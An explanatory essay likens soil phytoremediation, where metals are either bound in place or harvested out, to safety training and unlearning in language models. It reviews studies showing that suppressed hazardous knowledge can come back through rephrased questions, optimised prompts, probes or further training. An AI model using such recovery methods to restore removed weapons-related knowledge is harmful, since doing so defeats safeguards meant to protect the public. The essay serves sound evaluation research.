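# Lowering access to hazardous knowledge in AI models or removing it: a comparison with phytostabilisation and phytoextraction

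## How do stabilising and extracting a pollutant differ, and what is the counterpart in a language model?

Phytoremediation is the treatment of polluted soil or water with plants. It takes two main forms for soil with too much metal. In phytostabilisation, plants and soil additives make the metal less mobile and harder for living things to take up, but the total amount in the soil stays the same. In phytoextraction, plants draw the metal up into their stems and leaves, and a grower harvests the crop and takes it off the site. When this works, it reduces the amount of metal in the soil.

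Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, face a choice that looks much like this one. A model learns from an enormous body of text, and some of what it learns could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computers. Developers can train the model so that this knowledge rarely comes out, or they can try to remove the knowledge itself. They call their methods "unlearning", "erasure" or "removal", but it is often unclear whether the knowledge is gone. Soil scientists have spent some fifty years distinguishing pollutants that are out of reach from pollutants that are gone, using measurements in real fields, so their terms are worth learning first.

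### Total content and bioavailability

Enzymes from plants and soil microbes can break down petrol, many pesticides and some explosives in the soil into simpler, less harmful compounds. They can't break down metals, which are chemical elements. *Phytoremediation of Potentially Toxic Elements in Swiss Soils* (Gerner, Kugler and Thalmann, 2024), a review funded by the Swiss environment office, therefore rules out degradation methods for metals. It also rules out phytovolatilisation, in which a plant turns the pollutant into a gas and releases it through its leaves. This method works only for selenium and, with genetically engineered plants, mercury, and it puts the element into the air. The remaining options are to bind the metal in the soil or to remove it.

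Engineers can remove a pollutant by digging up the topsoil and replacing it, which Chaney, Reeves and colleagues (2014), in *Phytoremediation and Phytomining*, say costs about a million US dollars a hectare. Plants are slower, but people use them because they cost far less and leave a living soil behind.

Binding a metal makes sense only because the harm it does depends on more than its amount. Soil scientists measure a metal's *total content*, usually in milligrams per kilogram of dry soil, by dissolving a sample in strong acid and analysing the liquid. *Bioavailability* is the share of the total that organisms can take up. According to *Phytostabilization* (Bolan, Park and colleagues, 2011), a metal is bioavailable only if it comes into contact with the organism and is in a chemical form that can enter living tissue, which mostly means dissolved or easily dissolved. Laboratories estimate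 the bioavailable share by shaking soil with water or a mild salt solution and measuring how much metal dissolves.

The two numbers can differ widely. At La Calamine in Belgium, the zinc in the soil comes from mine waste and is largely zinc carbonate, which hardly dissolves. Santa‐Cruz, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *An Assessment of the Feasibility of Phytoextraction*, report that a 50% toxic effect required 36,000 mg/kg of zinc there, but 7,000 mg/kg or less at sites that zinc smelters had polluted.

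A low concentration of metal in the soil water is also weak evidence that a crop will take up little over a season, because the soil can replace what the plants remove. Santa‐Cruz and colleagues describe this with three terms from plant nutrition. *Quantity* is the total metal in the soil, *intensity* is the amount dissolved or loosely held at one moment, and *capacity* is how fast the solid part of the soil replenishes the solution as metal is removed. In one set of urban soils, plants had accumulated on average 2,000 times the copper that was dissolved around them, which is possible only if the soil kept resupplying it.

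Bioavailability also depends on the organism. Most plants take up very little lead, and Chaney and colleagues identify swallowing soil as the dominant risk from lead to children and wildlife. Santa‐Cruz and colleagues add that, for people who swallow dust, the total amount of a pollutant can be a better guide to danger than the fraction available to roots.

The distinction matters legally because, according to Bolan and colleagues, most soil law limits a pollutant's total content. A phytostabilised field can therefore pose little risk and still exceed the legal limit. Germany, Switzerland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia have limits for the fraction that dissolves in a mild salt solution. However, no single extraction test reproduces the amounts of several metals that different organisms take up.

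### Phytostabilisation

Bare mine waste is usually too acid and too poor in nutrients for plants to grow, so phytostabilisation begins with preparing the ground. *Phytoremediation monograph* (Ambaye, Battaglia-Brunet and colleagues, 2025), written for a European network of environmental regulators, describes the steps. The site team tests the soil and chooses additives: compost for nutrients and texture, limestone to reduce acidity, and sometimes biochar (a charcoal made for soils). Additives that feed plants can also make metal more mobile, so the team tests mixtures in flasks and pots before using them in the field. It then picks plants that tolerate the metal, cover the ground and keep the metal out of their leaves, where grazing animals would eat it. Grasses and herbs suit this better than trees, which on their own leave soil bare. On steep slopes, the team may lay nets to stop the seed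 washing away. Plant cover can establish in less than a year.

Two chemical processes account for much of the binding. In sorption, metal ions stick to the surfaces of iron and manganese oxides and of organic matter; most metals stick more firmly as the soil becomes less acidic. In precipitation, the metal combines with something in the soil to form a mineral that hardly dissolves. Lead, for example, combines with phosphate to form chloropyromorphite. Chaney and colleagues describe a field test on soil with about 3,000 mg/kg of lead, in which heavy phosphate treatment reduced the bioavailability of the lead to rats, pigs and people by nearly 70% without removing any lead from the field.

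Roots also help hold metal in place. According to CLU-IN's *Phytotechnologies*, an overview on a US Environmental Protection Agency website, metal adsorbs to root surfaces, forms complexes with substances that the roots release, or ends up in the vacuoles of root cells, storage compartments that keep it out of the sap rising to the shoots. *Phytostabilization of Mine Tailings in Arid and Semiarid Environments* explains that the canopy slows the wind that would blow dust away and the roots hold the soil against running water. Plants also draw up and evaporate water that could otherwise wash metal downwards. These effects limit the spread even of metal that has not been chemically bound. For this reason, *Field-Based Feasibility Assessment of Sorghum, Maize and Soybean*, a study of Romanian mining soil, treats reducing bare ground and dust as the main goal, and expects exposure to fall while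 the metal content hardly changes.

Bound metal can come loose again when soil conditions change, and site managers worry most about acidification. Acid dissolves some of the minerals that hold metal and drives metal ions off the surfaces they stick to. Pyrite, an iron sulphide common in mine waste, produces sulphuric acid as it weathers. Plants that fix nitrogen also make soil more acidic over the years, so even the plant cover can work against the treatment. Chaney and colleagues advise adding enough limestone to heavily polluted ground to leave some in reserve, because otherwise a later fall in pH (lower pH means more acidic) can kill the plants and reverse the remediation. How long a dose lasts depends on the climate. Santa‐Cruz and colleagues report that one application of lime was enough in semi-arid central Chile, while rainy sites on Russia's Kola Peninsula needed repeated ones. No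 single pH suits every pollutant, because a rise that binds zinc can make arsenic and some forms of chromium more mobile, as Bolan and colleagues point out.

Phytostabilisation was tested in a field trial at the Iron King mine in Arizona, where mining ended in 1969 and left a 64-hectare heap of tailings (ground-up rock from ore processing). *Effect of Re-acidification on Buffalo Grass Rhizosphere and Bulk Microbial Communities* reports that the tailings held 2.2 grams of lead, 2.6 of zinc and 3.1 of arsenic per kilogram, and that no plants grew on the surface, which had a pH of 2.3 to 3.7. Hammond, Root and colleagues (2022) followed the trial for three years in *Metal Lability and Mass Transfer Response to Direct-Planting Phytostabilization*. They tilled compost into the top 20 cm of most of the 24 plots, sowed native grasses and shrubs on some of them, and watered every plot. Each summer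 they drilled cores up to 90 cm deep to see where the metals were and how easily they dissolved.

The plants in the composted plots survived, and much less dust blew off the heap. Lead stayed in place, with less than 3% of it in easily dissolved forms in every treatment and every year. This was also true of the untreated control plots, so the compost and plants do not explain it. The compost raised the pH at first, but the surface then became more acidic each year, reaching a low of pH 2.7 in the third year. As the acidity increased, zinc, copper, nickel, manganese and cobalt became more mobile, and some of the metal moved deeper. The plots with the most compost and seed fared best, and their surface stayed above pH 4 throughout.

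Hammond and colleagues had expected compost and vegetation to buffer the acid and hold the metals near the roots. Pyrite-rich tailings are a severe test of that idea, and the watering roughly doubled the site's normal rainfall. Still, anyone who judged the treatment by its plant cover would have missed the zinc being released beneath it.

### Phytoextraction

A plant can take up only metal that is dissolved in the soil moisture. FRTR's *Phytoremediation*, a US federal guide to clean-up technologies, describes how the metal travels with water from the roots into the stems and leaves, where it accumulates. Growers have to harvest the plants because dead plants and fallen leaves would return the metal to the soil. They compost or burn the crop to shrink it, send the residue to a landfill, or to a smelter if the metal is worth money, and then sow again. Ambaye and colleagues estimate that the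 ash takes up less than a tenth of the volume that excavated soil would. The method reaches only as deep as the roots, and with the usual plants it works best in the top 30 cm.

Ordinary crops are nearly useless for phytoextraction. Chaney and colleagues give the example of maize on soil polluted with zinc and cadmium, which usually occur together at 100 to 200 parts of zinc to one of cadmium. Zinc starts to poison the maize at around 500 mg per kilogram of dry plant, when the plant contains only about 5 mg/kg of cadmium. Phytoextraction therefore relies on hyperaccumulators, rare species that tolerate a hundred to a thousand times the metal that normal plants contain. The alpine pennycress (*Noccaea caerulescens*) grows well with 25,000 mg/kg of zinc in its shoots, and some plants of a race from southern France reach 2,500 mg/kg of cadmium.

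Extraction works much better for some metals than for others. Cadmium and zinc become much more available to plants once the soil is slightly acid, below about pH 6.5, and Gerner and colleagues consider both good candidates. Nickel hyperaccumulators can cover their own cost as a source of ore. Lead is the usual example of failure. Its availability rises markedly only below pH 4, which is far too acid for most crops, and Gerner and colleagues found no suitable plant for a temperate climate. The University of Arizona's *Phytoremediation*, a guide for the public, states that phytoextraction does not work for lead. Since polluted soils often contain several metals, removing one may still leave the site unusable. For one Asian shrub, Santa‐Cruz and colleagues cite a clean-up time of at most 25 years for zinc and more than 1,000 years for lead.

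Researchers tried to increase plants' uptake of lead with chelating agents, chemicals that bind metal ions and keep them dissolved. Plants did take up more lead, but more metal leached away through the soil than entered the plants, and a single application of the agent EDTA would have cost about $23,500 per hectare. Chaney and colleagues write that the method "was never a good idea" and note that neither the US nor the EU had permitted it for over ten years. Extraction in general faces this difficulty, because metal has to become available before a plant can remove it, and available metal can also escape.

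### How long extraction takes

A rough estimate needs only four numbers:

years = (mass of soil × reduction wanted) ÷ (yearly harvest × metal concentration in the harvest)

One hectare of soil, 25 cm deep and weighing 1.3 tonnes per cubic metre, has a mass of 3,250 tonnes. To lower its cadmium by 4 mg/kg, crops must remove 13 kg. A crop of 10 tonnes a year containing 50 mg/kg of cadmium removes half a kilogram a year, so the job takes 26 years. If the soil must lose 1,000 mg/kg of lead and the same yield contains 100 mg/kg, the crops must remove 3,250 kg at one kilogram a year, which takes 3,250 years.

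Those inputs are illustrative. Gerner and colleagues collect field trials whose measured harvests allow a check for the same 3,250 tonnes of soil. For cadmium, the target is the Swiss guide value of 0.8 mg/kg, below which soil counts as unpolluted.

| Case | Reduction wanted (mg/kg) | Metal to remove (kg) | Removal per year (kg) | Years at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadmium, illustrative | 4 | 13 | 0.5 | 26 |
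| Cadmium, pennycress at Caslano, Switzerland (pH 5.2) | 2.0 | 6.5 | 0.46 | 14 |
| Cadmium, pennycress at Dornach, Switzerland (pH 7.3) | 1.7 | 5.5 | 0.11 | 50 |
| Lead, illustrative | 1,000 | 3,250 | 1 | 3,250 |
| Lead, black poplar at Podlesí, Czech Republic | 1,000 | 3,250 | 0.21 | about 15,000 |

The illustrative cadmium harvest is realistic for a good site, but the illustrative lead harvest is too high. In the two Swiss rows, the same plant grew in soils with similar amounts of cadmium (2.8 and 2.5 mg/kg), yet it removed about four times as much from the more acidic soil.

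These figures assume that every harvest contains as much of the pollutant as the first, but later harvests contain less. Santa‐Cruz and colleagues reproduce results from a four-year experiment with pennycress in lysimeters, which are soil containers from which drainage water can be collected. The cadmium in the shoots fell from 3,057 mg/kg in the first crop to 435 in the fourth, and the total in the soil did not fall measurably between the third and fourth crops. If uptake falls in proportion to the pollutant left in the soil, the 26 years in the illustrative case become about 52 for a soil that must go from 5 mg/kg to 1.

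Gerner and colleagues think that soil near the Swiss trigger value of 2 mg/kg could drop below the guide value within five years. That would require a reduction of about 17% every year. The best single seasons have exceeded that, but the researchers base their own longer projection on a reduction of about 10%.

Extraction does succeed where the excess is small. In a trial in Shaoxing, China, which Gerner and colleagues summarise, researchers planted nine plots in a paddy field with the stonecrop *Sedum alfredii*, with oilseed rape, or with both. The soil held 0.372 mg/kg of cadmium against a national limit of 0.3. Under the stonecrop, cadmium fell to 0.327 mg/kg after one year and 0.285 after two, which is below the limit. The first year's harvest contained 148 grams of cadmium per hectare. A fall of 0.045 mg/kg in 3,250 tonnes of soil per hectare corresponds to 146 grams, so the plants took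 up about as much cadmium as the soil lost. The figures match less well for the oilseed rape, where the soil lost the equivalent of 36 grams per hectare and the crop contained fewer than 6. Sampling error could easily produce a gap of that size, and so could cadmium washing away.

Results from pot experiments are a poor guide to how these methods perform in the field. Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Phytoextraction of cadmium-contaminated soil and potential of regenerated tobacco biomass*, grew tobacco on two Chinese soils. Two cuttings removed as much as 48% of the total cadmium in pots, but in the field they removed 9.4% on one soil and 6.2% on the other.

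### Taking out only the available part

*Bioavailable contaminant stripping* is an approach between binding a metal and removing all of it, in which plants take out the dissolved and loosely held metal and leave the rest. Santa‐Cruz and colleagues estimate that crops at a former wood-preservation site with copper in the soil could halve the exchangeable copper in 5 to 20 years, but would need about 9,000 years to halve the total.

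Stripping a pollutant from soil with plants has a lasting benefit only where the soil is slow to replenish what the plants take up. Acidification can speed up that replenishment.

In many extraction trials, the soluble metal in the soil fell by much more than the plants took up. At one arsenic-polluted site it fell by 1,230 kg per hectare, but the ferns had absorbed only 25 kg per hectare, leaving 98% of the drop unexplained. Measuring only the soluble arsenic would therefore have greatly overstated how much the ferns removed. The arsenic may have been unevenly spread, so that the samples taken before and after did not match. In other trials, metal may have leached into deeper soil. Santa‐Cruz and colleagues conclude that extracting metal with plants is feasible in principle, but that trials have not yet shown that the plants are responsible for the decline.

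Specialists disagree on which strategy should come first. Gerner and colleagues prefer extraction for metals, because a stabilised site still contains the pollutant and needs constant monitoring. Chaney and colleagues expect stabilisation to be the preferred method in many cases, since it costs less wherever the harvested metal has little value. The University of Arizona guide recommends extraction for small or valuable plots and for pollution that is spreading underground, and stabilisation for areas with too much soil to clean. Much of the disagreement is about how reliably, and for how long, the pollutant will stay bound.

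### Knowledge in a language model

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes the likelihood of each possible next word or piece of a word. To write an answer, it picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and computes again. The output depends on the model's *weights*, the numbers (many billions in a large model) used in the multiplications and additions that turn input into output. The model's knowledge is in these weights, but they contain no list of facts that someone could edit. A fact is usually spread over many weights, which also contribute to much else.

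Developers set the weights by training. They begin with random numbers, run text through the model in batches, and after each batch shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next piece of text more probable. This process lowers the *loss*, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the piece that came next. *Pretraining* is the long first round of training, on a large share of the public internet together with books and scientific papers. *Fine-tuning* is shorter training afterwards, on a smaller and more selected set of examples. *Safety fine-tuning* is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

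A language model acquires most of its hazardous knowledge during pretraining, usually without anyone intending it. A model trained on enough virology to help a medical student has also been trained on much of what a would-be attacker needs. Pretraining therefore corresponds to the contamination of the soil, and the hazardous knowledge arrives mixed with useful knowledge, as a pollutant can arrive mixed with fertiliser.

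What people can do with a model's hazardous knowledge depends on who holds the weights. The developer of a *closed* model keeps the weights on its own computers, so it can filter users' questions and the model's answers, and can change or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, run it without supervision and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A safeguard that works against someone typing questions may therefore fail against someone who can alter the weights, much as lead that plant roots cannot take up may still harm a child who swallows the soil.

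*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked chosen knowledge. The usual method is yet more training, with two collections of text. The *forget set* holds material that the model should lose, for instance papers on dangerous viruses. The *retain set* holds material on which it should stay as good as before, such as general biology or ordinary prose. Many unlearning methods then minimise a sum of the form

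*L* = *L*<sub>forget</sub> + λ · *L*<sub>retain</sub>

where the forget term gets smaller as the model's handling of the forget set departs from what it was, the retain term grows with any damage to the rest, and the number λ sets the balance between them. The definition of unlearning is about behaviour. It leaves open what has happened to the knowledge in the weights, and so does the formula, since a model can reach a low *L* either by losing the knowledge or by ceasing to use it.

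Researchers most often test unlearning with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which the Center for AI Safety and its partners published in 2024. It has 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each with four possible answers. The questions cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need but leave out anything too dangerous to publish, so the test is a proxy that can be shared safely. Blind guessing scores 25%. If a model scores 65% before unlearning and 26% afterwards, it no longer picks the right answers when asked in the ordinary way. The test measures what comes out under gentle conditions, which is closer to shaking soil with salt water than to dissolving it in acid.

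The comparison is meant to answer whether safety fine-tuning and unlearning stabilise hazardous knowledge or extract it, and which of the two developers should aim for. The counterpart of bioavailability is the *availability* of knowledge, meaning how easily someone can get it out of a model. The other proposed counterparts follow.

| In the soil | In the model |
|---|---|
| Total metal content | All the hazardous knowledge that the weights still hold |
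| Additives, binding and plant cover | Training after which the model declines or fails to answer |
| Acidification that frees bound metal | Later training, or another change, that brings the answers back |
| Harvest and removal | Deleting or overwriting whatever in the weights carries the knowledge |
| Resupply from the solid soil | Recovery of lost answers from related knowledge left in the weights |

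Each line of the table is a hypothesis, and some may be wrong. The first is already doubtful, because a laboratory can dissolve a soil sample and measure all its cadmium, but no one has a procedure for measuring everything a set of weights contains. The analogy is still testable because binding knowledge and extracting it should have different results. If a method only binds the knowledge, a modest change to the model should bring back much of it, including facts that nobody supplied again. If a method extracts the knowledge, restoring it should take about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. A method that removes only the most available part should fall between the two. It should score well at first, but the knowledge should then return slowly or suddenly, depending on how much related knowledge remains to replace what was removed.

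## How can hidden knowledge be told apart from removed knowledge?

Shaking soil with salt water measures how much metal is available now. Laboratories use *sequential extraction* to learn how tightly the soil holds the rest. They treat the same sample with a series of increasingly harsh reagents and measure what dissolves at each step. Metal that dissolves early is loosely held and could start to move after a small change in conditions, while metal that dissolves only in hot, strong acid will probably stay where it is.

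Tessier and two colleagues published the classic sequential extraction scheme in 1979, for river sediment. Until then, most laboratories had judged pollution by total metal content. The review *Utilization of Selective Extraction Techniques for Element Speciation in Soils and Sediments* recounts that Tessier's group thought this clearly wrong, because it treats every form of a metal as equally harmful. Their scheme has five steps. A salt solution displaces loosely attached ions, and a weak acid dissolves carbonates. A reducing agent then breaks down iron and manganese oxides, hot hydrogen peroxide and nitric acid destroy organic matter and sulphides, and very strong acids dissolve the remaining mineral grains. Bacon and Davidson (2007) point out in *Is there a future for sequential chemical extraction?* that some of these steps imitate what happens to real sediment through acid rain, burial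 away from oxygen, or dredging.

Laboratories soon used so many variants that they could hardly compare results. The Community Bureau of Reference (BCR), a European Commission body, therefore sponsored a standard procedure with three steps and a recommended fourth. It also issued reference sediments on which laboratories can check their technique. The values for one of them, in mg/kg, are:

| Step | Cadmium | Zinc | Lead |
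|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dilute acetic acid | 7.34 | 205 | 3.18 |
| 2. Reducing agent | 3.77 | 114 | 126 |
| 3. Hydrogen peroxide, then a salt solution | 0.27 | 45.7 | 9.3 |
| 4. Strong acid on the residue | 0.13 | 95 | 11.0 |
| Sum of the four steps | 11.5 | 460 | 149 |
| Strong acid on an untreated sample | 11.7 | 454 | 143 |

The first step dissolves 64% of the cadmium but only 2% of the lead, which is consistent with experience that plants can take up a useful amount of cadmium but hardly any lead. Testers of language models have no equivalent of the check in the last two rows, which compare the sum of all the steps with the total from a separate digestion. The two should match, and here they agree to within 5%.

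Even in soil, the fractions are only operationally defined, meaning that each is whatever a given reagent dissolves. A reagent meant for one mineral often attacks others, and metal freed in one step can stick to the remaining solids and be released in a later step. Bacon and Davidson give figures for a single sediment under the original and revised BCR procedures. Step 2 released 33 mg/kg of lead under the original procedure and 205 mg/kg under the revised one, while step 3 released 109 mg/kg under the original and 20 mg/kg under the revised. One group that used the original procedure on industrial soils concluded that lead binds preferentially to organic matter, but they would probably have reached a different conclusion with the revised procedure.

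The extraction procedure can also create the compound it is supposed to measure. Another group added phosphate to soil, found more lead in the most tightly bound fraction, and concluded that the treatment had immobilised the lead. Later work on heavily treated soil found that the insoluble lead phosphate had formed only during the extraction. Tests on language models have both problems.

### From a plain question to further training

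The mildest test is to ask the model plain questions, such as those in the WMDP benchmark. A score well above chance shows that the knowledge is available to anyone who asks. A low score or a refusal shows what ordinary users will get, but not whether the knowledge has been removed.

Rephrasing the question is a slightly harsher test. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) recounts an attempt to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. Other researchers recovered the information in several ways, including simply changing the format of the questions. Recovering knowledge this way is good evidence that it was never removed, but failing to recover it is only weak evidence of removal, since nobody can try every wording.

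The format of the answer matters as much as the wording of the question. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) put an optimised string of text before WMDP biology questions. The model got 53.9% right when they took the most probable of the letters A to D as its answer, but only 26.3% when it had to write its answer out. A tester would have concluded from the first format alone that the knowledge was still there, but would have found little sign of it using only the second.

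A long enough prompt could also supply the answers itself. Feng and colleagues estimate that the optimised string can hold about 1,500 bits and that about 1,430 would be enough to specify the correct answers. To test the idea, they built such a string with the help of a model that had memorised the test. The string raised the score of the original model, which had not memorised it, from 39.9% to 53.8%. They suspect that the string carried answers in, but the experiment doesn't rule out that it drew out knowledge the original model already had.

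A *linear probe* bypasses the model's answer altogether. As a model processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its internal activity. The tester leaves the weights unchanged and fits a simple formula to that list:

score = **w** · **h** + *b*

Here **h** is the activity, and **w** and *b* come from examples with known answers. If the formula then works on new examples, the activity contains information about the answers, though the model may never use it. A failed probe doesn't show that the knowledge has been removed, because the weights can contain information that does not appear in the activity the probe reads. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, a standard method that scrambles a model's activity on forget-set text, yet people have extracted answers from those models with hand-written prompts.

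The harshest test is further training, which changes the model's weights. Feng and colleagues regard it as an upper bound on what gentler tests can recover. But further training can also add new knowledge. When they trained Phi-1.5, a small language model, on multiple-choice questions about invented authors, its score rose on questions about *other* invented authors. Phi-1.5 was released before these authors were invented, so it could not have been remembering them. The questions evidently shared patterns that gave away some answers. When an unlearned model improves after further training, a tester therefore has to work out whether the training recovered old knowledge or added new knowledge.

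### A definition of removal

Deeb and Roger begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948, but we can imagine a second world in which it dates from 1949 and every text says so. If a developer trains a model in each world and applies the same unlearning method to both, the method has removed the information only if nobody could tell from the resulting weights which world they came from. The two sets of weights may still differ, because training involves chance, but the differences must not depend on the date.

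In symbols, the condition is

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where θ stands for the weights after training, *U* for the unlearning method and *Y* for the answer. *I* is the *mutual information*, the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *U*(θ))

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at the weights, and *H*(*Y* | *U*(θ)) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the answer is one of two equally likely years, *H*(*Y*) is one bit. The mutual information is then one bit if the weights determine the year, and zero if they give no information about it.

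This definition is much stricter than requiring a low test score. A model that declines to discuss the WHO can score low on a WMDP-style test while its weights still determine the answer. A model that avoids the right answer also fails the definition, because the avoidance reveals the answer. A score far below 25% on a four-choice test therefore suggests that the model has retained the information.

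The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out most of history as its founding date, but not 1949. Nobody can calculate the mutual information for a real model, since that would take many complete training runs in each imagined world. Deeb and Roger therefore designed an experiment that approximates it.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

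One way to tell hidden knowledge from removed knowledge is to apply an unlearning method to a set of unrelated facts, such as the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. The model is then retrained on some of the facts and tested on the others, which it can't infer from the ones it was retrained on. If it recovers them anyway, the retraining must have undone something that was suppressing the whole set, and the recovered facts must have been in the weights all along.

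Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Three sets of questions covered knowledge from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, subjects from a broad exam-style test called MMLU, and WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. Because many WMDP questions overlap, Deeb and Roger kept only 785 of them. A fourth set used randomly generated names and birth years, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. They used splits of 157 questions, retraining the model on four splits and testing it on a fifth. They did this twice, with a different test split each time, which keeps the sampling error to at most about 5.5 percentage points.

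They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, a method that trains the model to give the forget set a low probability, and one that trains it on wrong answers. For the main results, they kept the loss on the retain questions to 5% or less. They then calculated a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

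The recovery rate for pretrained facts was at least 88% with every method. This ratio slightly overstates recovery, because guessing alone produces some right answers. For example, if the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores, 83% of the knowledge would have come back. Even with this correction, it is unlikely that the methods had removed most of the knowledge.

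Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the historical dates with increasing strength, until the model could only guess on questions about the knowledge it was meant to retain. Retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material, so the need to protect other knowledge does not explain the methods' limits either.

The results differed for facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. RMU again left a high recovery rate on the birth years, but the rate stayed below 35% with the other two methods. Guessing alone would produce a rate of at least 25%, so these two methods had removed most of what the test can detect. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports a similar difference in models that handle both images and text. Pretrained knowledge faded more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge across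 eight unlearning methods. One reason, according to the paper, is that a fact added by fine-tuning can be removed perfectly and with no extra work by restoring the weights from before that fine-tuning, which isn't possible for pretrained knowledge.

Soil chemists faced a similar problem, because much of the early evidence on extraction schemes came from clean material that researchers had spiked with metal in the laboratory. Others doubted that the findings would hold for real soils, but many later studies of real soils found much the same thing. In language models, unlearning results already differ between invented facts and real knowledge, so tests on invented, freshly taught facts probably make the methods look better than they are.

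Two control experiments support the test. In the first, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the invented birth years, trained it on four splits and tested it on the fifth. The best score was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so the retraining had taught it little about the remaining people. In the second, they hid knowledge on purpose. They trained only the first half of the model's layers on the birth years, to 98% accuracy, and then only the second half to withhold some of those years. The score on the withheld years fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%, so the test can find knowledge that is known to be there.

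The retraining test is also sensitive to small mistakes. In an earlier version of the work, a few of the invented names appeared twice, with different birth years, and retraining seemed to recover the forgotten facts. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger removed them, and the result reversed for two of the three methods. The first control covers only the birth years, because no version of Llama 3 was trained without the historical dates or the WMDP material. For those sets, whether the facts are independent depends on how carefully the researchers chose them.

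Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a negative result would not prove that knowledge had been removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not release the others. The test also cannot handle skills such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into unrelated pieces. Removal may also be more than safety requires if the knowledge becomes hard enough to access. The 2024 experiments covered three methods on a fairly small model, so they provide little evidence about newer methods.

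### The background level

Deeb and Roger could aim for zero because they chose facts that nobody can infer. Most hazardous knowledge can be partly inferred. A model trained on a wide range of permitted biology will answer some questions about dangerous viruses correctly even if its training data included no papers about them. The usual formal definition of unlearning takes as its ideal a model trained from scratch without the forget set. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out that such a model may still get part of the forget set right by generalising, so by that definition an unlearning method should remove only the *additional* knowledge that came from the forget set.

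Soil scientists face the same issue with metals, which occur naturally in rock and therefore in every soil. They compare a polluted site with the *background level*, the amount found where no pollution occurred. The cadmium target in the Swiss trials, for example, was the guide value for unpolluted soil rather than zero. The comparison needs care because soils vary so much. *Determination of trace elements bound to soils and sediment fractions* (Hlavay, Prohaska and colleagues, 2004) reports that the amounts of metal that mild reagents extract often vary by more than 50% between samples.

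Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, measured a background level for image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. One of their datasets, CIFAR-10, has ten kinds of picture, such as aeroplanes. They trained a classifier on nine kinds and tested it on the tenth. It scored 0% because it had never learned to give that answer. They then fitted a linear probe to its internal features, using labelled pictures of all ten kinds. The probe recognised 77% of the pictures of the missing kind. The figure was 94% for the original classifier, which had trained on all ten kinds.

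The never-exposed classifier contains no trace of the missing pictures, but its features still separate them because what it learned about edges, shapes and textures from the other nine kinds also works on the tenth. A tester who took zero as the standard would wrongly conclude that the model had hidden knowledge of them.

How high the background is depends on what else the model learned. The table gives the accuracy of the probe on the missing classes.

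| Dataset and classes left out | Original model (%) | Never-exposed model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 of 10 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 of 10 | 94.0 | 67.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 of 100 | 75.0 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 of 100 | 75.9 | 60.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1 of 200 | 60.8 | 46.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 of 200 | 66.1 | 30.4 |

In each dataset, the background falls when more classes are missing. In the third row, the never-exposed model does better than the original. Results for single classes vary widely in that row, but the comparison at least shows that a probe cannot distinguish the two models.

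Using the right baseline changes some verdicts on unlearning methods. Gao and colleagues applied six methods to CIFAR-10 classifiers to remove one class, and all six brought the ordinary score below 1%. After two of them, Random Label and SalUn, a probe still reached about 92%, nearly as high as on the original model, so these methods had hidden the class and removed almost nothing. The probe reached 85% after UNSIR and between 62% and 75% after the other three. The scores for those three look like failures when compared with zero, but they are below the background of 77%.

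Gao and colleagues trace much of the hiding to the last layer, which turns features into an answer. Unlearning mostly shifted that layer away from the forgotten class and left the features clustered as before. When they let the methods change only the last layer, so that every feature stayed the same as in the original, the ordinary score in this experiment still fell to 0.01% or less. In the soil comparison, this corresponds to binding a contaminant without removing any of it.

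They also developed a variant that pushes the probe's accuracy down to 31% in one case, far below the background. Whether this is an improvement depends on the purpose. Someone who wants their photographs removed from a model has no claim on what it learned from other people's photographs. The origin of hazardous knowledge matters less. Natural arsenic is as poisonous as spilt arsenic, and a dangerous answer that a model works out from permitted texts can do as much harm as one that appeared in its training data. The background may therefore be too high, in which case a developer would have to remove some permitted knowledge as well.

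Gao and colleagues worked with images, and a probe trained on labelled pictures has far more help than a person questioning a chatbot. Their percentages therefore don't apply to language models, but their reasoning does, because language models also reuse what they learn in one subject when they deal with another.

### Relearning cost

A measure that allows for the background is the cost of relearning. The tester counts how much training an unlearned model needs before it regains its old accuracy, then does the same for a model that never had the knowledge. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, introduced a ratio of this kind, which they call the Anamnesis Index:

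index = training that the unlearned model needs ÷ training that a never-exposed model needs

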